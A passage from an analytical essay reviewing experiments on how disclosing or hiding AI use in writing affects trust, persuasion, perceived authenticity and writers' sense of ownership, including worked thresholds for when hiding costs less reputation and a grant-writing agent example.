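The Arizona finding matters because hiding AI use would never be worse for a writer's reputation than disclosing it if exposure did no more damage than disclosure. If exposure does twice as much damage, hiding is better for the writer's reputation on average when the chance of being caught is below 50%. If it does three times as much, the threshold is 33%.

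The South Carolina estimates put the loss of trust at 0.01 points for early disclosure and 0.51 for exposure, so an agency loses less trust by hiding its AI use only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%. That threshold is fragile because the estimated loss from early disclosure is so close to zero. Given the spread of the ratings and the size of the groups, the true loss from early disclosure could plausibly be as large as 0.17 points, which would raise the loss from exposure to 0.67 and the threshold to about 25%.

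An individual's position may be quite different. JT lost about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale when readers learned that AI had written the whole message. If exposure had taken another half point from JT, as it did from the CDC, the total loss would have been 1.9 points. Hiding AI use would then have lost JT less trust on average than disclosing it, unless the chance of exposure exceeded 74%. This is only an illustration, because the half point comes from another experiment. The result differs because an established agency has little to lose by admitting AI use, while a person who admits that AI did all the writing may already have lost most of the trust that exposure would take.

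The threshold also depends on what the writer wants. The CDC's label lowered the posts' ratings, but the late group had already rated the posts when it learned about the AI use. If a writer needs a single document to be believed once, as a grant applicant does, disclosure would do its harm during the review, while exposure might come after the decision. A writer who will need the same readers' trust for years has more reason to disclose.

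### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

The chance of being caught using AI depends partly on whether readers are suspicious. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), a University of Michigan study, tested this with 647 US adults in November 2024. Each participant imagined receiving an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had drafted all four. When recruiting, the researchers described the study as being about social perceptions and did not mention AI.

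Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. One group had no information about how Alex wrote the email. The others had learned that Alex wrote it "word by word", that Alex generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing, or that Alex could have done either. The researchers standardised the ratings within each scenario, so zero in the table is about average and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

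| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the origin | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about the email's origin thought as well of Alex as readers who were told that Alex had written it; the difference of 0.04 is well within chance. Readers who were told that AI had written it thought far worse of Alex. The experiment is unusually close to the case of a person who signs agent-written text without editing it, and the results give such a person a strong reason not to disclose the AI use. Because every email came from ChatGPT, the experiment does not show how readers would have judged emails that people had really written.

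The "could be either" group shows what happens when somebody raises the subject. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones:

impression when uncertain = (1 − *q*) × impression if human + *q* × impression if AI

Here *q* is the probability that readers assign to AI authorship. The figures in the table give (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 19%. Across the four scenarios, the values ranged from 14% to 24%. Yet 46% of the same participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 46% includes light editing, while the experiment offered only messages written entirely by AI or entirely by a person. The researchers also note that readers may have given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since a false accusation could seem worse than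 being fooled. In that case, their real suspicion was higher than 19%.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 more Americans, using a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results replicated those of the first. Readers again penalised known AI use, and those who knew nothing about a text's origin assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a known human writer. Readers' perception of less effort and their doubt that the words reflected the sender's real feelings fully accounted for the penalty. These two factors resemble the commitment and authenticity in Schilke and Reimann's account, although the two teams worked with different theories.

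People who used AI heavily were no more likely to suspect others of using it. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day penalised disclosed use slightly less than people who rarely or never used it. Without a disclosure, both groups tended to assume that a person had written the text. Similarly, Long and colleagues found that explicitly denying AI use did not make the CDC posts significantly more credible than saying nothing, so readers apparently had little suspicion to begin with.

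### What this implies for the chance of exposure

Suspicion is different from exposure. A reader who suspects AI use may think slightly less of the writer without ever learning the truth, while one who suspects nothing may hear it from a colleague. The Michigan results imply that *p* is low for ordinary messages, because readers have no reason to look. Any exposure would have to come from a detector, an informant or the writer's own slip.

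Mild suspicion changes the calculation only slightly. Suppose that exposure brings twice the penalty of disclosure, and that a reader who never learns the truth still applies 19% of the disclosure penalty, as in the "could be either" group. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected penalty for hiding is 2*p* + 0.19 × (1 − *p*), in units of the disclosure penalty. This is smaller than the penalty for disclosing when *p* is below about 45%, compared with 50% when readers suspect nothing.

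Professional readers may be more alert. Molnar told Dolan that his field might be "living in a bubble", since many university teachers now look for AI use as part of the job, and he plans to test whether high stakes make people more vigilant. But vigilance doesn't make readers accurate. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked people with training in machine learning to guess the origin of research abstracts. Of 33 abstracts written entirely by a model, participants identified three and suspected some AI involvement in ten more. They also suspected AI involvement in 18 of the 32 that people had written unaided. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small, but abstracts from a stronger one would probably be no easier to spot.

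Journals also rely on trust. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), editors and reviewers said they depended largely on what authors reported. One remarked that "there is no proof in any sense", and another worried that a statement such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much heavier use. Someone who signs an agent-written document could likewise understate the AI's role instead of fully disclosing or hiding it, but that is a poor choice for their reputation. The Arizona experiments suggest that even admitting to AI proofreading reduces trust, and the signer would still risk being caught for the use they left out.

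### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality counts only the writer's reputation and leaves out the reader, who may rely on a signature as testimony that the signer knows the contents to be true. If the signer has not checked them, that reader is misled even if nobody finds out. A low *p* reduces the writer's risk but does not make the signature more honest.

Formal rules also add penalties separate from trust ratings, such as the misconduct findings that the medical editors' committee warns of. A sanction *F* adds to the loss from exposure, so hiding is the better choice only when *p* < *d*/(*e* + *F*). With invented figures of 1 for disclosure, 2 for exposure and 8 for losing a grant or a job, the threshold drops from 50% to 10%. Rules work partly by making hiding a worse choice, and a severe sanction can do this even when detection is rare.

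Hiding AI use repeatedly also raises the risk of being caught. Suppose that each hidden document has a 2% chance of exposure, and that exposure loses a person twice as much trust as disclosure. The risk for a single document is far below the 50% at which hiding and disclosing lose the same amount of trust on average. But if readers mark a person down once for being an AI user, rather than again for each document, the relevant risk is the chance of being caught at least once, which passes 50% at the 35th document. Someone who hides that an agent drafts their weekly report would reach that point within a year.

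The choice also affects other people. Dolan quotes Molnar as saying that heavy AI users can come across as more articulate "unless they admit that they used AI", which leaves people who write unaided at a disadvantage. Schilke and Reimann warn that if nobody enforces a mandatory disclosure rule, only honest people are penalized. They recommend robust enforcement and presenting AI use as a normal part of the job. Enforcement would raise *p* and normalizing AI use would lower *d*, and either would make disclosure the less damaging choice more often.

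### Whether the penalty is shrinking

If AI use lowers trust because it seems abnormal, this effect should weaken as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann make this prediction in their 2026 paper, reasoning that a familiar practice no longer prompts people to question someone's effort and sincerity. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether the effect will fade.

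The available measurements over time show little sign so far that the penalty is fading. The Michigan penalty was still there after seven months. Schilke and Reimann's experiment with the dismissal notice and its supplementary replication also found a penalty. *The authenticity penalty* (2026), a trade magazine's summary of 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 participants, reports a small penalty that stayed stable from March 2023 to June 2024. These periods are short, and the longest ended more than two years ago, when far fewer people used AI at work.

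The penalty for disclosure does not always appear. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects, and notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews used only US, Dutch and UK samples. The Tokyo experiment extends the finding to Japan, but it is unclear whether the penalty is equally large in countries with different attitudes to AI.

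In an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, half of the 69 participants knew the origin of each abstract and the other half had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, human-written abstracts got an average trust score of 0.78 from those who knew and 0.38 from those who had to guess. For abstracts that a person had written and AI had edited, the scores were 0.83 and 0.28. The researchers conclude that disclosure raised trust even in fully AI-generated abstracts, but there the scores were 0.54 and 0.51, which is practically no difference.

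The comparison group explains much of this. Its members had to estimate how likely it was that a model had been involved, so nobody read an abstract without thinking about AI. Knowing the origin probably removed readers' doubts about human-written abstracts, and it had little effect on their view of the others. Participants also rated the abstract and the research behind it, not a person who had admitted using AI. The experiment therefore does not contradict the Arizona results, which compared disclosure with silence.

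It may, however, show how disclosure will affect trust once readers suspect AI everywhere. Saying nothing about AI protected Alex because readers assumed that a person had written the email. If readers instead assumed by default that an agent had drafted what they read, saying nothing would no longer protect the sender, and disclosure would reduce trust little by comparison, even if readers disliked AI writing as much as before. People who write their own documents would then find it harder to convince readers that they had.

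## Labelled policy arguments, news and stories

Most of the disclosure experiments asked readers what they thought of a particular writer, such as JT or Alex. But many agent-written documents reach people who know nothing about the writer and mainly want to know whether the contents are right. For these readers, a label matters if it changes what they believe.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether labels make short arguments about public policy less persuasive. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, with one of four claims: that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers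 chose topics on which few people have firm views, because a label can only weaken a message that would otherwise persuade people. Participants then read about 100 words in favour of the claim and rated their agreement again.

GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the message came from an expert AI model trained in US policy, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author. Participants picked which of ten supposed models or experts they wanted to hear from, but everyone assigned to the same topic read the same text.

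### Believing the label without discounting the argument

The messages raised agreement by 9.74 points on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) give the averages for each label, all on scales from 0 to 100:

| What readers learned about the author | Rise in agreement | Judged accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
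| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| Nothing | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. After adjustment for topic and initial opinion, the AI label was 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more persuasive than no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The study therefore rules out a large loss of persuasiveness but not a small one. At the largest losses within those intervals, the AI label would have removed about a quarter of the human expert's persuasive effect and a little under a fifth of the unlabelled message's.

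The researchers report that 92.0% of readers who saw a label believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one), so readers had not simply ignored it. These figures are slightly too high, because they match the share of participants who passed a check that also passed people who named the wrong author but had not wondered about it until asked. When the researchers excluded the 86 people who failed, the AI label's disadvantage against the human label grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points. These results may reflect a mild preference for human experts, but it is much weaker than the penalty JT suffered.

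A simple model shows how readers can believe a label and still be persuaded. Suppose that

change in opinion = *A* + *w* × *C*

where *A* is the force of the evidence in the message, *C* is how credible readers find the author, and *w* is how much weight they give to the author. A label can affect opinion only through *C*. It will have no visible effect if *C* stays the same, or if *C* falls but *w* is close to zero. Gallegos and colleagues asked readers who they thought the author was, not how far they trusted that author, so their results fit either explanation.

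The messages give some reason to think that *w* was small. GPT-4o was instructed to include two expert sources and a quotation from a specialist. The message on drug imports, for example, attributed a figure on foreign ingredients to the Food and Drug Administration and quoted one of its directors. A reader who accepts that figure relies mostly on the agency and needs to trust the author only to have copied it correctly. The researchers likewise suggest that labels have little effect on logical, fact-based messages, and that the penalty might be larger for more personal appeals.

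There are also reasons to think that *C* barely moved. Both labels included the word "expert", which may have reassured readers about the AI. No named person could seem lazy or insincere for having used AI, and such doubts seem to drive the disclosure penalty for known individuals. Of the readers who saw no label, 31% thought that AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Those readers were already more suspicious than Alex's, so an AI label would have added less information. Their suspicion cannot explain the small gap between the two labelled groups, however.

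The result seems to conflict with the Macquarie experiment, in which readers said they were less likely to use JT's information when AI alone had written the message. But those readers were predicting their own behaviour, while Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading. People may overestimate how much an author's identity will affect them.

Other studies of persuasion have had mixed results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health communication, describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of texts that correct false health claims. An "AI-written" label made the texts less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. The review also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and fell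 more among those who thought they were talking to a person. The policy experiment shows only that a label doesn't always reduce persuasion.

### "Generated", "assisted" and "influenced" news

News readers usually cannot check a report themselves, so they rely on the reporter and the outlet to have done so. *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider, compared news messages labelled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". Readers found the "AI-generated" messages least credible, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News*. Readers' AI literacy mattered less than the researchers had expected.

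That ranking does not show whether the milder words avoid a penalty, and another experiment suggests that they don't. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, told 683 people about specific tasks that AI had performed in producing the news. They used a conjoint design, in which each participant judges items that differ in several features so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Disclosing any of these tasks reduced trustworthiness, though by different amounts.

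*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) offers an explanation for the ranking. Readers doubted labelled headlines, even true ones or ones written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done everything. They would be less likely to assume this about a headline labelled "assisted" than one labelled "generated". But this explanation does not fit the results for the CDC's posts or the Arizona experiments, in which softer wordings did not help. A label's wording probably helps only when it convinces readers that a person was in charge.

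About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred detailed disclosures, even though these had lowered their trust, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted further detail on demand. In interviews, participants said that whether they checked an article's sources depended mainly on their interest in the topic, and then on trust, while whether they would subscribe depended mainly on trust. This is tentative because the study had few participants, but it suggests that the same reader may consider the subject when deciding whether to check an article and the publisher when deciding whether to return.

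### When the label makes false posts more believable

All the messages in the policy experiment were accurate, so it could not show whether a label helps readers resist a false argument. Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* tested that in China in spring 2024. They took articles from an official website that debunks scientific rumours and had GPT-4 rewrite them as posts in the style of Weibo, a social media platform. Four posts were accurate and four repeated the rumours. The posts covered cancer risks from food, washing food, heart health and preventing eye disease.

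Each of the 433 participants rated the reliability of all eight posts from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly added a red notice to some of the posts, warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". This is more like being exposed by an AI detector than like a writer disclosing AI use. The researchers expected the notice to make readers more careful, so that they would rate accurate posts higher and false ones lower.

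The notice had the opposite effect, lowering the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raising that of false posts. The size of the increase for false posts is less certain. Lin and Zhang report a coefficient of −0.922 relative to labelled accurate posts, but this is not simply the difference between labelled and unlabelled false posts. If it is the interaction term, which would fit the strength of the interaction they report, the notice raised the rating of a false post by about 0.71 points (0.922 − 0.209) and narrowed the gap between true and false posts by about 0.92 points.

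Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, so the notice helps false claims that sound factual. They also suggest that it hurts accurate posts by removing the impression of a human expert who can explain the science and answer for it. They did not measure either belief. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. In a pretest, the accurate posts had scored above 3.5 and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5, so readers who moved towards the middle of the scale out of uncertainty would have marked accurate posts down and false ones up.

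Disliking AI did little to protect readers from false posts. On both health topics, the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts more among people with more negative attitudes towards AI. On food, the label still made false posts more credible to these people, but by a smaller amount. On disease prevention, their attitudes made no clear difference to how they rated false posts.

The experiment also tested the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion in which people who care about a topic examine the arguments, while people who don't care rely on surface cues such as who the author is. Readers who cared more about the topic should therefore have reacted less to the notice. In three of four tests, how much readers cared made no significant difference to the notice's effect. In the fourth, which used false posts about disease prevention, the notice raised the posts'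 credibility more among readers who cared more. In the policy experiment, prior knowledge of the topic made no difference to the label's effect. These results suggest that readers who care or know about a topic may not judge an agent-written document on its arguments alone.

The findings come from eight posts, and participants knew from the start that some of them were wrong. Lin and Zhang also think that favourable attitudes to AI in China may have contributed to the results. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that labelling an agent-written report will lead readers to find its mistakes.

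### Stories and perceived authenticity

The label's effect is more consistent for fiction. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing, giving people identical texts and varying only the stated author. They found a small penalty for AI disclosure that persisted from 2023 to 2024. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers learned of AI involvement, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

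The researchers tried many ways of reducing the penalty, but none did so reliably. According to their *Online Appendix*, they varied the narrator's perspective, the emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots, and they had readers first look at articles about AI's impressive abilities. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in two further attempts.

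Their last three experiments are the most directly relevant to people who disclose that they used an agent. Some readers were told that a participant in an earlier study had written the story, others that a participant had written it using AI, and others that an AI model had written it. ChatGPT had written the stories in two of the experiments, and the third used human-written winners of a short-story competition.

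| What readers learned | ChatGPT stories (856 readers) | ChatGPT stories (665 readers) | Prize-winning human stories (1,572 readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.80 | 5.76 | 4.94 |
| A person wrote it using AI | 5.43 | 5.32 | 4.64 |
| AI wrote it | 5.39 | 5.44 | 4.58 |

The figures are average ratings of the story's appeal. The story was rated no more appealing when a person used AI as a tool than when the AI wrote it alone, and the differences were well within chance. AI help had done JT little harm in a work email, but readers of a story may see it as a substitute for the author's own work. The first experiment also included a version in which the AI wrote the story but was described as a tool that people use, and its average rating was 5.28.

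In these experiments, disclosure lowered a story's appeal by 0.33 to 0.44 points, and lower perceived authenticity statistically accounted for at least four-fifths of each loss. After the researchers adjusted for how authentic readers found the story, the remaining difference ranged from 0.08 points lower to 0.01 higher. Perceived authenticity had the same role in every experiment that measured it. But the researchers did not manipulate it, and readers may have called a story less authentic because they enjoyed it less. Adjusting for how much readers liked the author also removed most of the penalty.

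The penalty was also small compared with the differences between stories. Among the five prize winners, the most and least appealing were about 2.6 points apart, more than six times the effect of the label. In one experiment, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another story, and the label had no detectable effect on how many did. The label did not clearly reduce appeal in that experiment either, so this is weak evidence about behaviour.

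### When readers weigh the author

Measuring the gap between the AI and human labels in standard deviations of readers' ratings makes stories and policy arguments comparable. In the last three fiction experiments, the AI label lowered appeal by roughly a fifth to a third of a standard deviation. In the policy experiment, it lowered judged accuracy by about 0.07 of a standard deviation, which is indistinguishable from zero.

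One explanation is that a story is valuable partly as an expression of somebody's experience, so its origin is part of what readers judge. A policy argument can be just as good whoever made it, if its evidence is sound. On this account, letters to friends belong with stories, which is consistent with the penalties they received in the Tokyo experiment. News and popular science fall in between. They make factual claims, but readers who cannot check the claims use the author as evidence of whether they are true, so a label can make them believe the claims more or less.

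Simpler explanations are also possible, because the experiments differ in more than the kind of text. The policy readers saw the word "expert" and the fiction readers did not, and the policy experiment measured changes of opinion while the others collected ratings. The difference in measurement cannot fully explain the results, since judged accuracy was also a rating and hardly changed. Raj and colleagues told some readers to judge a story's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty was about the same. Telling people to assess a text on its merits, which is often the job of grant reviewers and managers, may therefore not stop its origin from affecting their judgement. A proper test would use the same labels and questions for every kind of text, and none of these experiments did. The policy, science and fiction experiments had all finished collecting data by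 July 2024, so readers who have since become used to AI may respond differently.

An unsigned market summary full of sourced figures probably resembles the policy messages, and its readers may not mind that an agent wrote it. A personal statement is closer to a story. A grant proposal resembles both, because it uses evidence to support a method and also commits a particular person to carrying out the work.

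Readers will see more labels as laws and online forums require them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the EU's AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, required clear labels on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* indicates that recent amendments left this duty unchanged. In the wording quoted by Search Engine Journal, the Act exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

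The exemption gives the label a narrower meaning than it had in the experiments. Altay and Gilardi's readers were often wrong to assume that a labelled headline had involved no human work. If publishers label only what the Act requires, a label will mean that no person both checked the text and took responsibility for it, so readers will have better reason to discount it. An agent-written report that an editor has reviewed can appear without a label. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research in which labelling only some false news as false made the unlabelled false items more believable. Labelling only some AI text could similarly lead readers to assume that a person wrote an unlabelled report.

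## Writers' sense of ownership over AI-drafted text

An editor who takes responsibility for an agent-written report may still feel that it isn't their own work. *Between the Spark and the System* (Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) outlines the theory behind much of the research on psychological ownership. According to this theory, people come to regard something as their own by controlling it, putting time and effort into it, and knowing it closely. Someone who writes a report alone does all three, whereas someone who commissions one from an agent may do very little of any of them.

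### The ghostwriter effect

The idea that people sign AI text without feeling that it belongs to them comes from two postcard experiments in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023). In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the researchers asked 30 people to each make four postcards to a friend, as though visiting New York, and post them on a blog-style website. They wrote one postcard themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI postcard, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last as it was.

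Participants then answered the question "To whom should this text belong?" on a scale from −50 (me) to +50 (AI). They mostly assigned the AI's postcards to the AI. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the website's blank author field, and most put their own names. The researchers called this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen participants thought that labelling AI text should not be mandatory, and one expected readers to be offended that the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

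More influence over the text seems to have raised ownership, but the evidence is indirect. Participants who edited a postcard or chose one from three did not attribute it to themselves reliably more than those who were just given one. Their feeling of control predicted ownership better. For any given method, ten more points of felt control went with about two more points of ownership, and people felt more in control when they could edit. But someone who already thinks of a postcard as theirs may also say that they controlled it. With 30 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small direct benefit of editing.

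Personalisation made no detectable difference to participants' sense of ownership, even though the personalised texts were somewhat closer to their own writing. Everyone answered 18 writing prompts and uploaded five old texts. For half of the group, the researchers used this material to train GPT-3 on each person's style. The other half got generic postcards but believed that theirs were personalised too. The result is weak, since the data were only 2.4 times as likely if personalisation had no effect as if it had one. It also shows only that a real match in style adds little for people who already believe that the AI has learned their style. FundingClaw draws on an applicant's earlier papers, and this result suggests that matching her style may not increase her sense of ownership over the proposal.

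### Crediting an AI and crediting Sasha

Human ghostwriters often go uncredited too, so the mismatch might have nothing to do with AI. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 new participants two postcards each. The researchers said an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author or authors from a menu that included their own name, "AI" and "Sasha".

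Seventy-nine participants credited Sasha and 71 credited the AI. The researchers report very strong evidence of a difference (a chi-squared of 31.92), but that figure cannot be right. Each person made both choices, so the test should compare only those who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. With a gap of eight people, the chi-squared cannot exceed 8. The published figure matches a comparison of the 71 people who credited the AI with the 17 who did not credit Sasha. Depending on how the choices overlapped, the correct result could be anything from fairly convincing evidence of a difference to a gap easily explained by chance.

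The effect on ownership ratings was in the same direction and also modest. Participants felt the postcard was more theirs when they thought an AI had written it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reasons they gave may explain the difference. Some said Sasha's feelings might be hurt or that the text was Sasha's intellectual property, while others compared the AI to a word processor. Not everyone thought a human ghostwriter needed credit either. One participant likened the job to that of a personal assistant, who wouldn't normally sign the letters.

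Whether people felt that a postcard's text belonged to the ghostwriter was only weakly correlated with whether they named the ghostwriter (0.24 for the AI and 0.26 for Sasha). The design of the author field may have mattered more. Among people who simply received a postcard, 23% mentioned AI when the field was blank, compared with 74% when AI was an option on a menu. The two experiments differed in other ways, but asking writers directly is probably a good way to get them to disclose AI use.

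### Guiding the AI and handing over the task

In the postcard experiments, people could not tell the AI what to write. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had 31 people produce short stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by prompting GPT-3.5. On a seven-point scale, ownership averaged 1.80 after a three-word prompt, 3.90 after a prompt of 50 to 100 words, and 4.57 after a prompt as long as the story. People who wrote the story alone averaged 6.29. In a second experiment, prompts longer than the story did not increase ownership further. Participants took nearly as long to write the 150-word prompt as to write a whole story, about 8.4 minutes compared with 9.5, but still felt much less ownership of the result.

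Zwingmann and colleagues made a comparison closer to the one between AI-assisted and agent-written documents. They asked 400 people in the UK to act as journalists and write a short article on a website with GPT-4o mini built in. In the augmentation condition, participants wrote the article themselves and could then have the AI revise or polish it. If they entered only bullet points, the AI prompted them to write a full draft in their own words. In the automation condition, they entered a title, some keywords and a length, received a draft, and edited it as they saw fit.

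Ownership averaged 5.45 out of 7 with augmentation and 3.97 with automation, a large gap of about one standard deviation. But one of the six statements behind the score was "The article felt like a product of my own efforts", which was truer for people who had written the article. Nobody wrote without AI, so the experiment does not show how much ownership people lose when AI only polishes their work. Scores varied much more with automation, and some people evidently still felt that the article was theirs.

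Participants in the automation condition also felt less like journalists (4.37 against 5.14), and the difference in ownership statistically accounted for this. The effect was about the same for an article on the teacher shortage as for one on pineapple pizza, although the researchers had expected it to be bigger when the topic mattered more. This may be because the topics differed little in how meaningful participants found them, and the study took a median of 11 minutes. Someone who has spent a year on the idea behind a proposal might care more about who writes it up.

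Using an agent for the whole job resembles the automation condition because the person briefs it, waits for a draft and edits. Zwingmann and colleagues distinguish their system from autonomous agents, and the differences mostly suggest that an agent would leave its user with less ownership. Their AI turned a person's keywords into a short article, whereas FundingClaw also does the research and plans the project, so its user controls fewer of the decisions and may know less about how they were made. A three-word prompt was at most 2% of the length of Joshi and Vogel's stories. At that ratio, the brief for a 5,000-word proposal would be up to 100 words, which is a plausible length for a real one.

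Users have some control over their sense of ownership, though. A researcher who rejects FundingClaw's questions and substitutes her own has done more than the participants who entered keywords. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports that people in teams that build software by instructing AI assigned ownership to whoever set the intent and guided the process, not to whoever produced the code.

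### Leading the work and understanding it

For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues had 64 people describe at least one recent task they had done with AI, ideally one that felt like theirs and one that did not. The responses were collected in August 2026. Most participants were heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks, so the answers suggest explanations for feelings of ownership but do not show how common each one is.

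Respondents tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One who had reviewed everything described being "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". So checking an agent's draft carefully may not make it feel like your own. Respondents felt more ownership when they rewrote the text or rejected bad output, because some people worked out what they wanted to say by seeing what they disliked. Others felt that the text was still theirs because they had trained a model on their samples and instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the postcard experiment, in which everybody had supplied writing samples. The feeling of ownership may come from the work of setting up the model rather than from how closely the output resembles the person's own writing.

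People could feel ownership of work they could not have done alone. 42% of respondents said they could definitely have completed the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two people who could not draw used AI to illustrate their own stories, and one felt that this honoured their "younger self". The disowned tasks were more often emails, formatting and other chores that people could do but preferred to hand over. A researcher who considers grant applications a chore may therefore feel no loss when an agent drafts one, while another may feel that the agent has finally expressed her idea properly.

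People did seem to need to understand the result to feel that it was theirs. One respondent did not understand much of the code that AI had written for them, did not consider it their work, and did not "even feel responsible for it". That would be an uncomfortable position for someone who has signed an agent's report and must answer for it.

Here too, feeling ownership was separate from being willing to disclose AI use. Some respondents disclosed it to avoid taking too much credit. Others were proud of the work but did not disclose AI use because they feared stigma, which was reasonable since people who disclose it are trusted less. Several preferred to explain how they had used AI because a bare label might suggest that they had done nothing.

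### Who thinks disclosure is necessary

Fang and colleagues, whose participants answered yes or no from either the reader's or the writer's side, varied four features of how the writer had used AI:

- **Replaceability** is how far the writer could have produced a comparable text without AI.
- **Effortfulness** is how much time and work the writer put in, even with AI's help.
- **Intentionality** is how far the writer had a concrete plan and steered the AI towards it, as opposed to letting the AI lead.
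- **Directness** is how much of the AI's output went into the final text with few or no changes.

The table shows how moving each feature from low to high multiplies the odds that a participant called disclosure necessary. A figure below 1 means that participants were less likely to call it necessary. The figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' logistic regression, and the writers' column combines each main effect with its interaction term.

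| Feature at its high level | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Effortfulness | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Intentionality | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| Directness | 2.56 | 2.27 |

Directness more than doubled the odds for both readers and writers. The finding on replaceability is less certain than the others, because the paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of high and low replaceability. If participants read them as printed, the effect would be reversed.

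Intentionality, or whether the writer steered the AI or let it lead, had opposite effects on readers and writers. When the writer let the AI lead, readers' odds of wanting disclosure were more than three times as high, while writers' odds were about a quarter lower.

The evidence for the readers' response is much stronger than for the writers'. The interval for readers runs from 0.17 to 0.50, well below 1, the value that indicates no effect. For writers, the paper's standard errors imply an interval of about 0.8 to 2.4, which includes 1. The data show convincingly that the two groups respond differently. The safest interpretation is that readers, unlike writers, see an AI-led process as a strong reason for disclosure.

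Fang and colleagues suggest that writers are generally less inclined to disclose AI use because people tend to credit good results to themselves, and because AI is now so embedded in writing software that they hardly notice its contribution. The researchers also think the gap is probably larger in practice, since participants who imagined themselves as writers may have answered "yes" to appear honest.

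Suppose an experienced researcher runs FundingClaw from prompt to finished PDF and submits the result. Replaceability is high because she could have written a comparable proposal, and directness is high because the agent's words go in unchanged. Effort and intentionality are low. If 80% of readers in this situation called disclosure necessary (an invented starting point), the model would predict that about 53% of writers would too. If she steered the agent towards a detailed plan of her own, the predictions would be about 54% of readers and 61% of writers. Steering brings the two shares closer together, mainly because fewer readers call disclosure necessary.

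A newcomer who could not have written the proposal alone would face a wider gap. If the replaceability effect holds as the researchers report, the same starting point gives about 90% of readers and 61% of writers when the agent leads. Yet Wei and colleagues' respondents often felt most ownership of things they could not have made without AI. A newcomer could be proud of a proposal and consider it her own while reviewers thought she owed them an explanation.

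These percentages also come from participants who knew how the proposal came about, whereas real reviewers see only the finished text. Only the signer knows how far the agent led, and on this evidence the signer is unlikely to see that as a reason to mention it.

### Remembering and defending the text

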